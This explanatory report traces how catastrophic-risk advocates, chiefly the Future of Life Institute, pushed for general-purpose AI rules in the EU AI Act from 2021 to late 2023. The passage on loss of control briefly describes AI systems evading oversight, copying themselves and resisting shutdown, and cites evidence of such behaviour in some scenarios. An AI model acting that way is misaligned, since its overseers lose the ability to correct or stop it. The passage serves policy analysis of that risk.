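# AI safety advocacy and catastrophic risk in EU policy

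## How the EU makes AI law, and where catastrophic risk was missing

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU adopted it in 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems used for a particular purpose, such as sorting job applications. A smaller part concerns general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Providers, the companies that develop these models and place them on the EU market, have extra duties if a model carries "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models.

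The Commission's first draft had no specific rules on these models. From 2021 on, a few organisations that feared catastrophe from advanced AI campaigned for such rules, and then for stricter ones. They also appealed to national parliaments and the EU's leaders, and protested in Brussels. The field also included organisations that worried mainly about discrimination and surveillance.

### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

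Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or the breakdown of a society. Existential risk is the most extreme form, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. People could cause a catastrophe by misusing a model, for instance to help create a pandemic. But much of the advocacy concerned loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

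Definitions of loss of control differ in how much they require. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that shows providers of general-purpose models how to meet their duties. It covers risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) is stricter, requiring that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". A model that resists shutdown until engineers cut the power would meet the code's definition but not the report's. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control, as well as cases in which AI systems actively undermine it. Even a permanent loss of control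 need not mean extinction; *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) lists the marginalisation of humanity among the possible results.

Researchers who expect such outcomes point to where the technology is going. Companies are building systems that make and carry out plans with less and less supervision, and developers cannot yet be sure that training gives a system the aims they want. A system with other aims and enough skill to evade oversight or copy itself would have a reason to stop people from correcting it. The *Singapore Consensus* cites evidence that today's systems already use limited abilities of this kind in some scenarios. Other researchers doubt that systems will become capable enough, that they will tend to behave this way, or that companies will deploy them with so few checks. Bengio and colleagues attribute the wide range of expert opinion to these disagreements. Experiments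 have not settled the matter. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, scored existing studies on whether they measure what they set out to measure and whether their results apply in other settings. It rated the plausibility of loss of control as weak on present evidence, but attributed that rating to the immaturity of AI testing and cautioned that the rating does not show the risk to be low. This makes it hard for lawmakers to decide when to act, since preparation may take years and the evidence may arrive late.

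### The organisations

Eight safety organisations, meaning groups concerned mainly with catastrophic risk from advanced AI, recur in the European debate. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit that aims, according to its *About us* page, to reduce "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". The Future Society, a non-profit with staff in Europe and the United States, develops proposals for AI governance. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies lawmakers to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. PauseAI, a protest movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants an international halt to the training of the most powerful models. Pause IA campaigns for the same halt in France. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation, tries to reduce existential risk by informing public debate. The French Centre pour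 la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) combines research and teaching with policy work. SaferAI, another French non-profit, works on methods for measuring and managing the risks of AI models.

Three rights organisations (groups mainly concerned with harm to fundamental rights) matter most here. European Digital Rights (EDRi) is a Brussels-based network of European digital rights groups. Access Now defends the digital rights of people at risk around the world. AlgorithmWatch, with offices in Berlin and Zurich, investigates how automated decisions affect people and societies.

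### From proposal to law

An EU law normally starts with a proposal from the Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament, the Council or a citizens' initiative can ask for a proposal, but the Commission decides whether to make one and must give its reasons, as the Council of the EU explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The Commission then sends its text to the Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council, in which ministers represent the national governments. The two bodies have equal standing. Each may amend the text, which becomes law only if both approve identical wording.

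In the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the technical detail, and the member states' ambassadors take up the more sensitive points. The government holding the rotating presidency drafts the compromises. Under Slovenia's presidency, the working party discussed the proposed AI Act on eight days between July and mid-November 2021, and 18 governments sent written comments on its first 29 articles, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text* (2021). In the Parliament, committees do the equivalent work. One member, the rapporteur, steers the text, and the other political groups appoint "shadow rapporteurs" to follow it for them.

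The Parliament and the Council usually settle their differences in a trilogue, a closed negotiation that includes the Commission. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) describes the process. Each side first adopts a negotiating mandate. In the Parliament, a committee can adopt the mandate, but one-tenth of the members can force a vote of the full house. Between 2019 and 2024, members challenged 20 of 187 committee mandates and overturned none. The negotiators work from a four-column document that shows the three institutions' positions and the developing compromise. Officials handle technical questions in separate meetings, and politicians negotiate the rest. The Council and the full Parliament must still approve the deal. Members of the Parliament can table amendments at this stage, but adopting one would reopen the deal with the Council, so the text agreed in trilogue nearly always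 becomes law.

Trilogues are the standard method, and Del Monte counts 973 meetings in the five years to 2024. She also cites a judgment in which an EU court criticised the absence of detailed and uniform minutes. This thin record makes it hard to check later who was responsible for a given phrase. Before the mandates are fixed, an outside organisation can approach Commission officials, national experts, rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, and much of what they produce eventually becomes public. Once the trilogue begins, a small group of people controls the text, and an organisation without a contact among them can do little.

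Drafting continues after a law is adopted. The AI Act leaves much of its detail to technical standards and, for general-purpose models, to the code of practice. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025) places the code "at the centre of heated discussions". Groups that lost an argument over the law could raise it again during the drafting of the standards and the code.

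### Product safety and intended purpose

The Commission modelled the AI Act on EU product-safety law, which puts the first duty on the manufacturer. Before selling a product, a manufacturer must analyse its risks, make sure it meets the applicable rules and record the evidence in a technical file. The European Union's guide *Conformity assessment* explains that the manufacturer may do this check alone for some products, while an independent "notified body" must take part for others. Manufacturers may choose to follow harmonised standards, which are technical specifications from recognised European standards organisations. Authorities presume that a product that follows these standards complies with the law.

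A product's intended purpose determines which rules apply to it. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable synthetic fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer must meet one standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams, even if the fabric is identical, because different things could go wrong. Everyone can tell from the stated use which dangers to test for.

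National authorities monitor products once they are on sale. The EU regulation on market surveillance (EUR-Lex, 2024) allows them to inspect premises unannounced, buy samples under a cover identity and take those samples apart. They judge a product by its intended purpose or by reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. If it endangers people, they can order the company to correct it and can have it withdrawn from shops, recalled from buyers or destroyed.

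These arrangements suit a toy or a kettle. The maker knows what the product is for, a defect injures a limited number of people, and inspectors can remove the remaining stock. The arrangements are much less suited to an AI model that could contribute to a catastrophe. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, made this argument about the finished Act in *The EU AI Act* in 2024. It expected that correcting problems after they occurred would be enough for the models of that time, which were fragile and bad at long tasks. For later models, it wanted outside evaluations before development and before release, partly because thieves could take a model before it reached the market and nobody could then get it back.

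### The April 2021 proposal

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) addressed "specific uses of AI" and sorted them into four levels of risk. It would ban uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. High-risk uses, for example in recruitment, education or border control, would remain legal, but providers would have to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before selling their systems. Limited-risk uses would have to meet transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. All other uses would face no new obligations.

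Whether a system counted as high-risk depended on its intended purpose, an approach the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* presents as "in line with existing product safety legislation". The Commission had considered mandatory requirements for all AI systems, whatever their risk, but chose the narrower option to keep costs down. Most respondents to its public consultation also favoured a risk-based approach. The Commission limited its list of stand-alone high-risk uses to systems whose risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future". This is a sensible guard against speculation, but it also excludes any danger that, like loss of control, rests on a forecast about more capable systems.

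A company that sells software for ranking job applicants must assess it, because the software's stated use is on the high-risk list. But the software might run on a language model from another developer, who offers the model for any use. That developer has stated no purpose that would put the model in the high-risk tier. Such models already existed in April 2021, as OpenAI had released GPT-3 in June 2020.

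Boine and Rolnick attribute the omission to the debates that shaped the proposal. When the Commission set out its approach in a White Paper in February 2020, public debate about AI centred on statistical tools such as COMPAS, a program that scored American defendants on their likelihood of reoffending and that journalists had found to be biased against Black people. The harm in such cases falls on individuals in a known setting, and better data can reduce it. The proposal's testing requirements reflected this view of harm. Testing of a high-risk system did "not need to go beyond what is necessary to achieve" its intended purpose. But general-purpose models pick up abilities that nobody planned. Boine and Rolnick suggest that GPT-4 could play chess probably because its training data happened to contain descriptions of games. Under the draft, a company testing its recruitment software would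 check that it ranked applicants accurately and fairly, but would have no duty to find out whether the underlying model could also help someone attack a power grid.

So the draft made no one responsible for assessing catastrophic risk from a general-purpose model. The model's developer had no such duty, and companies that did have to carry out an assessment could limit it to the use they had declared. In *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, a note for the Parliament's research service, Madiega (2023) reports that scientists warned of a loophole and that FLI was among those calling for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency instead proposed a compromise text under which general-purpose systems would have no intended purpose in the legal sense, and selling one would trigger none of the Act's requirements.

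Civil society groups and some academics thought the product-safety approach paid too little attention to fundamental rights, including harms to whole groups of people (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). Their objection only partly overlapped with that of the safety organisations, because rights groups could get much of what they wanted from a longer list of banned and high-risk uses, while safety organisations needed the law to cover AI models themselves.

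The final Act kept the concept of intended purpose, which still causes problems. *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that some providers of general-purpose systems were trying to reduce their obligations by excluding high-risk uses in their terms.

Gstrein and colleagues give the dates of the Act's passage, and *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, by the law firm DLA Piper, gives the dates when parts of the Act began to apply. The later entries concern the AI omnibus, a 2026 law that simplified and delayed parts of the Act. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) comes from the talks that led to the omnibus.

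| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 29 November 2021 | Slovenia's Council presidency proposes to exempt general-purpose AI |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | The Council settles its position |
| March 2023 | FLI publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| 14 June 2023 | The Parliament adopts its position, with rules for "foundation models", a name then common for general-purpose models |
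| 8 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a political agreement in trilogue |
| 13 March 2024 | The Parliament approves the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on certain uses begin to apply |
| July 2025 | The Commission publishes the code of practice |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of providers of general-purpose models begin to apply |
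| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the AI omnibus |
| 17 April 2026 | The Council's secretariat circulates a revised mandate for the omnibus negotiations |
| 2 August 2026 | Original starting date for most of the remaining rules, some of which the omnibus delayed |
| December 2026 | The duties for general-purpose models apply; some of the delayed rules do not yet |

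## The case for covering general-purpose AI, 2021 to 2022

The Commission invited comments on its proposal, and two groups that work on catastrophic risk replied in August 2021. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) on 4 August, and Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) followed on 10 August with *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*. These six researchers worked at a university in Valencia and at two Cambridge centres, one of them the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Both groups asked the Commission to address AI systems with many uses, and in 2022 FLI drafted the missing articles itself.

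### One model, many products

The argument began with intended purpose, the concept on which the Commission's draft depended. The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (March 2022) illustrates the difficulty with this concept using two image-recognition systems, one that spots signs of skin cancer and one that spots potholes. Each has one intended purpose, but a system that can do both has two, and a general-purpose system has many more, including some its developer never planned. For example, OpenAI built GPT-3 to generate text, but beyond a certain size the model could also do calculations. Any list of uses a developer writes in advance is therefore likely to be incomplete.

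In August 2021, FLI wanted a "complete risk assessment of all of an AI system's intended uses", along with foreseeable misuse, as quoted in *Literature note on Future of Life*, a commentary on its position paper. A developer could still have narrowed such an assessment by declaring fewer uses. In 2022, FLI instead proposed a definition based on what a system can do, whether or not anyone intended it.

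A flaw in a general-purpose model can reach every product that relies on it. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) estimates that a single language model can support several hundred applications. Its most detailed example is bias against Muslims. The news outlet Science|Business reported that when Stanford researchers gave GPT-3 the opening of a joke, "Two Muslims walked into a", it produced a violent ending two-thirds of the time. Offensive answers were far less common when the joke was about Christians, Sikhs or Jews. The institute warned that this bias could affect news articles, teaching materials and chatbots, and that small companies might discover it only while experimenting with the model. The paper also cites models that had spread extremist content or revealed personal data, and a GPT-3 chatbot that had recommended suicide.

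The companies that build these products are badly placed to find such flaws. FLI expected them to be mostly European firms using American models, and argued that they could not understand the full range of risks. OpenAI's method of selling GPT-3 supports this. Customers sent text to the company's computers and received text back, so they could test the answers but could not examine the model or its 570 gigabytes of training text. FLI also drew on a paper by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI. ALLAI had warned that small businesses might find it impossible to make someone else's model comply with the Act, and that even with the developer's help, they would bear full responsibility for any damage and have no proper way to seek redress.

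FLI concluded that the original developer should have its own duties, because developers know their models best and one assessment by the developer would spare hundreds of companies from repeating the work. This argument concerned efficiency and fairness as well as safety, and it gave politicians who worried about European competitiveness a reason to support stricter rules. However, the May paper does not estimate the cost of either arrangement. It also concedes that developers cannot foresee every use. FLI's draft therefore required them to meet most of the high-risk requirements only "to the fullest extent possible", without explaining how an inspector would decide whether a company had done enough.

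### A hiring tool and a medical assistant

Suppose a developer sells access to a language model that is biased against Muslims and often gets drug doses wrong. A recruitment firm uses it to rank job applicants, and a start-up uses it in an app that answers patients' questions. The AI Act assigns duties to companies and penalises those that neglect them, while other laws determine who compensates an injured person. The question here is who must find the two flaws before the products go on sale.

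Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, the recruitment firm would seem responsible for checking the hiring tool, since it sells the tool for a high-risk use. The firm would have to answer for the quality of data it has never seen, while the developer could argue that it had no obligations. Clarke and colleagues considered a nearly identical case, in which one company adapts another's general language model for legal or healthcare decisions. They found it unclear which company had to comply, and warned that the uncertainty could create loopholes.

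The medical assistant might not be covered by the high-risk rules at all. Clarke and colleagues pointed out that digital assistants giving medical, legal or financial advice did not appear to fall within any of the draft's eight high-risk areas. The Commission could add new uses to the list later, but only within those areas. Unless the start-up's app counted as a medical device, which would bring in separate safety rules, its main duty under the Act would be to tell patients that they were talking to a machine, and nobody would have to check the doses.

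FLI's text would apply to the developer before either product existed. The developer would have to meet the Act's standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full, consider foreseeable misuse, and keep looking for new risks as customers found new uses. An independent notified body would also have to assess the model before the developer could sell it. A competent assessment should have a good chance of finding the bias, which Stanford researchers found with a single sentence, but it might miss the wrong doses if nobody thought to test medical questions.

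The recruitment firm would keep its own duties, because FLI wanted several companies in a supply chain to count as providers at once. Its draft did not make this clear. One sentence made a company that adapted a model "one of the providers", while the next treated the original developer as the provider "unless" another company had adapted the model. A developer could have read the second sentence as ending its responsibility as soon as a customer modified the model.

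### Why the papers barely mention extinction

The position papers contain very little about catastrophe. The Cambridge submission uses the word "existential" only in the name of the research centre. Its examples of harm to society are digital assistants that steer people towards certain products or ideologies, and fake content that erodes trust in science. FLI's May paper lists risks to "fundamental rights, health and safety" and has no scenario in which people lose control of an AI system. The three main recommendations in FLI's 2021 paper are to account for present and future risks, to strengthen fundamental rights and to boost European innovation.

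A few technical requests do reflect the longer-term concern. Clarke and colleagues wanted the article on robustness to mention "alignment", the researchers' term for making an AI system pursue the aims people want it to. They proposed mechanisms that would stop a system if its inputs or outputs left a predefined safe range. They also suggested that the EU's public database might record how much computing power had gone into a system. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wanted the Act's advisory board to monitor general-purpose AI, because larger models would probably acquire other "unexpected and potentially risky" abilities. According to its *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*, FLI developed its position in consultation with the Center for Human Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which studies how to keep advanced AI under human control.

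The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was more direct with American officials. In comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was preparing voluntary guidance on AI risk, it urged action on scenarios that could be "catastrophic or even existential". One explanation for the difference is the structure of the EU proposal. The Commission could add a use to the high-risk list only if it threatened health, safety or fundamental rights, and documented bias in GPT-3 met the proposal's standard of evidence much more easily than a forecast about future systems. Focusing on documented bias also made it easier to work with rights organisations. FLI's Risto Uuk wrote a joint article with Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, *The EU AI law will not be future-proof* (2022).

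FLI could have made a stronger safety case without speculating about the future. In March 2022 the press reported that researchers had reversed a drug-discovery model so that it searched for poisons, and that it had suggested 40,000 possible chemical weapons. Boine and Rolnick later used this case to show that some dangers come from a model's capabilities rather than from biased data. FLI's May 2022 paper mentioned chemistry only as a field in which general-purpose AI was useful. By mid-2023, however, FLI was asking negotiators to cover systems that could create dangerous chemicals or plan over long periods (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

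The articles that FLI drafted in 2022 would still have helped with some catastrophic risks. A duty to assess foreseeable misuse could have covered a model that helps people make weapons, even though nobody sells it for that purpose. It would have applied less well to loss of control, which need not involve misuse. The nearest provision was the duty to keep checking for new risks, but a developer could have met it without testing whether a model resisted correction.

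### From exemption to partial coverage in the Council

The Council's first response, an exemption Slovenia proposed in November 2021, was the opposite of what FLI wanted. Under the new Article 52a, any company that gave a general-purpose system a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider and be responsible instead of the developer. In the example, the recruitment firm rather than the model's developer would now clearly be responsible for the hiring tool.

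The presidency reasoned in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report to ministers, that a developer might have little or no influence over whether a product that incorporated its system complied with the law. FLI had raised the reverse concern, that the company selling the product might have little or no influence over the model. Both problems are real, and together they favour giving duties to both companies.

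People concerned about catastrophic risk had mixed views on the Slovenian text. In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor called it a "double-edged sword" because it would exempt the systems that most needed checking but also create a legal category to which lawmakers could later attach special rules. Another thought that developers would "basically be unregulated" and preferred this to badly designed regulation, which would be harder to replace. A third doubted that the provision had anything to do with keeping very advanced AI under control, because its definition covered ordinary functions such as image recognition and translation.

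France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the approach. Its text of 13 May, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and gave developers duties of their own. It did so by redefining "intended purpose", which for a general-purpose system would now refer to the system's "possible use" in a high-risk setting. A developer could no longer avoid the rules just by declaring no purpose. The French and FLI drafts still differed in how much they required of developers.

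| | FLI's draft, March and May 2022 | French presidency's draft, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any system able to perform generally applicable functions | Systems that the provider intends for such functions and that customers may use in high-risk settings |
| Requirements | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in full; all other high-risk requirements as far as possible | Risk management, data quality, documentation, information for users, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; nothing on human oversight |
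| Check before sale | A notified body takes part | The provider checks its own compliance |
| Exemptions | None | Small and medium-sized companies; providers that exclude all high-risk uses in good faith |

The last and most important exemption let a developer escape the new duties by ruling out high-risk uses in its instructions. The exclusion would not count if the company had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". For example, if a developer forbade customers to use its model for hiring and then learned of a significant trend of recruiters ignoring the ban, it would have to take measures to stop them. The exemption for small companies had a different weakness, since it depended on the company's size and not on what its model could do.

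FLI may have contributed to the reversal, since its March paper had used the same article numbers, 4a to 4c, for much the same subject. But it belonged to a wider group pushing in this direction. The May paper mentions that several governments had commented on the Slovenian article and that committees in the Parliament had proposed their own rules. Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the Parliament, had already suggested a version of FLI's approach. These documents do not show whose argument persuaded the French officials.

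### Can a model be risky before anyone uses it?

Technology companies objected that risk depends on how a model is used. OpenAI told EU officials in its *White Paper on the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* in September 2022: "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system". It said it would not support a customer who used GPT-3 to decide which applicants were eligible for a job, but might support one who used it to suggest wording for a job advertisement that a person would then review. On this view, the Act should regulate the first use but not the second, and impose nothing on the model itself. Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on large AI developers, according to *TIME* reporting republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

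Ten industry associations made a broader version of the objection in a joint statement on 27 September. BSA (2022), the software trade association that led the group, argued that covering general-purpose AI would overturn the Act's risk-based approach. The associations expected it to create "virtually impossible" obligations for low-risk AI and seriously damage open-source development, in which programmers publish their work for others to reuse.

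The Commission had defended its draft on similar grounds. A spokesman told Science|Business that the Act focused on the "intended use" and not "the technology as such", and that the Commission could extend the high-risk list if new dangers appeared. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist who had warned about the flaws of these models, defended the approach on more practical grounds. He argued that people can judge whether a particular self-driving car is safe, but that researchers did not yet know how to evaluate a general-purpose model in the abstract. He thought it sensible to start with applications and adjust the rules as the science improved.

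FLI replied that some properties matter across many uses. Its policy director Jared Brown gave the example of a model that cannot detect when its answers are uncertain. This flaw does little harm in a model that recommends films but could be dangerous in one that prescribes drugs. His colleague Mark Brakel added that if lawmakers regulated only known uses, they would have to amend the Act every time a new one appeared. Liang himself gave another reason to examine the model. Attackers can plant false information online that ends up in a model's training data, and every product that relies on the model may then be affected.

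OpenAI was right that the harm from a biased model depends on what people do with it, and a rule that treated advertisement-writing like applicant-screening would waste effort. But who should look for the bias is a separate question. By OpenAI's own account, it reviewed new customers, monitored how they used GPT-3 and blocked abuse, which weakens the claim that developers have no influence over their customers. Liang's objection was harder to answer in 2022. FLI wanted notified bodies to certify general-purpose models when nobody had agreed on the tests, and a certificate based on poor tests could have given buyers false confidence.

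OpenAI also found a defect in the French draft. A company would lose its exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse, which gave companies an incentive not to study how people might misuse their models. OpenAI proposed to exempt providers that ruled out high-risk uses, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. This would have rewarded companies for studying misuse, but it would also have left the largest developers outside the main requirements, with each initially deciding whether its own measures were reasonable.

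The Czech Republic, which held the presidency in the second half of 2022, chose to postpone the decision. Its proposal from late September would let the Commission define developers' duties in implementing acts, which are detailed rules that the Commission adopts after a law is in force. Open Future, a European think tank, noted that this part of the text was unchanged when the Council adopted its position on 6 December. According to the press release, *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022), certain high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems that companies integrate into high-risk products. The Commission would first have to hold a consultation, conduct a detailed impact assessment and consider technical feasibility.

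In the example, the developer of the flawed model could expect some duties eventually but would not yet know what they were. FLI had won acceptance that developers might have duties for models with no declared purpose, but it had not secured the independent assessment it wanted. The Council's text still covered general-purpose AI only through its connection to high-risk uses. A model that could help someone make a weapon would not have to be tested for that danger if no company had built it into a high-risk product. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council's vote, and the Parliament had not yet adopted its own position.

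## The 2023 negotiations over the most powerful models

ChatGPT and other new systems led members of the Parliament to reconsider their draft position and postpone a committee vote planned for 26 April 2023, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency. Over the rest of the year, the dispute moved from whether the Act should cover general-purpose AI to what it should require of developers of the most capable models.

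### The pause letter and the lawmakers' reply

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree to a public and verifiable pause. Elon Musk and more than 1,000 other technology figures backed the letter within weeks, according to The Jerusalem Post, and it later passed 31,000 signatures.

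During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This was a far higher bar than the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had proposed in Brussels a year earlier, when it asked developers to meet most requirements only as far as possible. The signatories also wanted lasting measures from governments, including new regulators, independent auditing and certification, liability for harm, and the tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. Nine days later, FLI stressed in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not seeking to stop all AI research or to withdraw systems already on the market.

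Twelve members of the Parliament, from five political groups, replied in April. They included the two rapporteurs for the AI Act, Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat. In *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023), they accepted FLI's "core message" that powerful AI needed significant political attention. They warned that inaction could widen the gap between AI development and people's ability to steer it, and urged companies to keep control of the systems they were building.

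The members rejected some of FLI's "more alarmist statements", without specifying which, and did not endorse the pause. Tudorache called the demand for one "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*. The members instead asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit. They also promised to add rules "specifically tailored to foundation models" to the AI Act, which they described as a law about specific high-risk uses. With this promise, the people drafting the Parliament's text publicly accepted the need to regulate more than those uses.

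It is hard to say how much the open letter contributed, because the lawmakers had other reasons to act. The members attributed their rethink to the rapid improvement of AI and the public's new access to it, and committees in the Parliament had proposed rules on general-purpose AI in 2022. FLI probably added urgency, and its demand for a pause may have made binding rules look moderate.

### Parliament's rules for foundation models

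On 14 June 2023, the Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. A new Article 28b in the European Parliament's text set out what a provider had to do before releasing a foundation model:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks that remained
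- check the sources of the training data and look for possible biases
- achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity
- limit energy use and waste, once standards for this existed
- give companies that built products on the model the documentation and instructions they needed to comply with the Act
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database

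Providers of models that generate text, images or other content would also have to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

These duties applied whatever the model's purpose, and they covered open-source models too. In the medical assistant example, the model's developer would have to consider foreseeable health risks, such as wrong drug doses, before any start-up built the app. It would also have to consider whether the model could help someone make a weapon, a danger that the Council's text covered only through high-risk products.

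"Corrigibility" is a term from AI safety research that means people can correct a system or shut it down. It is the closest the article came to addressing loss of control. The Parliament did not define the word or specify a test for it, and it does not appear in the final Act. The text was also vague about the role of independent experts. It mentioned them as part of an appropriate method of testing, so a developer might have argued that another method was just as good.

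The Parliament placed the same basic duties on every foundation-model provider. It treated the biggest models differently only in the tasks it gave to a proposed AI Office, an independent EU body. The office would decide what counted as a "large training run", record known cases and report every year on the development of foundation models. This resembled the tracking FLI had called for in March, but developers would have no extra duties for a large training run.

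### What FLI asked of the negotiators

Once both positions were settled, FLI could support the parts it preferred from each and try to fill the gaps. In *FLI Position Paper*, written for the trilogue negotiators in July, Brakel and Uuk (2023) praised the Parliament for giving most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose systems. In 2022, FLI had based its case mainly on bias and unreliable answers. Brakel and Uuk now referred openly to non-state groups that might use AI to develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons cheaply, and to "technical alignment failures", in which a model pursues something its developers did not intend.

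Their first demand was for one broad legal category covering foundation models, generative AI and all other general-purpose systems. They feared that companies might avoid the foundation-model rules by selling a system only as a finished product and barring European businesses from building on it. They cited Anthropic's Claude, then available only as a stand-alone product, as an example of a system outside the foundation-model category. This concern seems overstated, since Article 28b also applied to stand-alone models. Their objection to the Parliament's phrase "broad data at scale" was stronger, because a future developer might train a general-purpose model mostly in simulated environments and claim that the definition did not apply.

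FLI based its second demand on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check whom they serve. An AI provider would have to record what its business customers planned to do with a model, check regularly whether they were doing it, and restrict or withdraw access if the provider found a risk. Brakel and Uuk pointed out that Microsoft had proposed such checks for sensitive uses and that OpenAI also supported them. The checks might catch a company that was quietly using a model for something dangerous. They would work less well for open-source models, because a developer cannot withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded.

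A related proposal would require providers to build automatic logging into their systems. A customer that noticed a dangerous event would have to suspend use of the system and inform the provider. FLI argued that risks to society as a whole usually emerge gradually and may be discovered only through monitoring after release.

The most demanding request was for an outside check before release. A notified body would examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and accredited auditors would test the system for dangerous capabilities, possible use in weapons and risks to society as a whole. Without a certificate, the provider could not release the system. FLI noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged the need for independent audits. But Percy Liang had objected in 2022 that researchers did not yet know how to evaluate such models in general, and that objection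 still applied. FLI cited new work on tests for extreme risks, but did not say which result should make a model fail.

The remaining demands concerned loopholes and supervision. FLI wanted the negotiators to:

- delete the Council's exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses in their instructions
- put the duties in the Act itself, since leaving them to later implementing acts would cause delay
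- count harm to "society as a whole" when deciding whether a system was high-risk
- create an independent AI Office, tell it about planned releases and give approved researchers access to advanced models
- have the Commission publish a review of the law every two years, including the rules on these models

FLI wanted strict duties for all general-purpose AI and did not ask for a separate tier for the most capable models. The idea of tiers gained support in the trilogue, where negotiators wanted to control the largest developers without placing the same burden on everyone. According to ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation*, the negotiators agreed that the most powerful models would face stricter controls on data and risk. By the end of October, a deal seemed close.

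### The case for self-regulation

In November, France came out against binding rules for foundation models, with support from Germany and Italy. Brussels Signal's *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on AI rules* (2023) reports that officials from the Parliament walked out of a meeting in protest. On 18 November, the three governments circulated a joint paper. An unnamed Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war" in a Euractiv report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2023) republished.

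These three of the EU's 27 governments represented almost half of its population, and under the Council's voting rules they needed only one more government to block the law. Spain, which held the presidency and negotiated for the Council, could not safely promise the Parliament anything the three opposed. Time was also short, because the European elections of June 2024 would bring in a new Parliament.

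Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a short document describing the model's capabilities, limits, and results on bias and security tests. A governance body could check the cards, and companies could report suspected violations to it. There would be no penalties at first, but the EU could introduce them after an impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem.

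The governments argued that the risks of AI lie in its applications "rather than in the technology itself", as OpenAI and the Commission had in 2022. They also opposed writing "un-tested norms" into law. This second objection had some merit, because the Parliament wanted appropriate levels of corrigibility and interpretability when nobody had agreed on how to measure either, and a code is easier to correct than a law.

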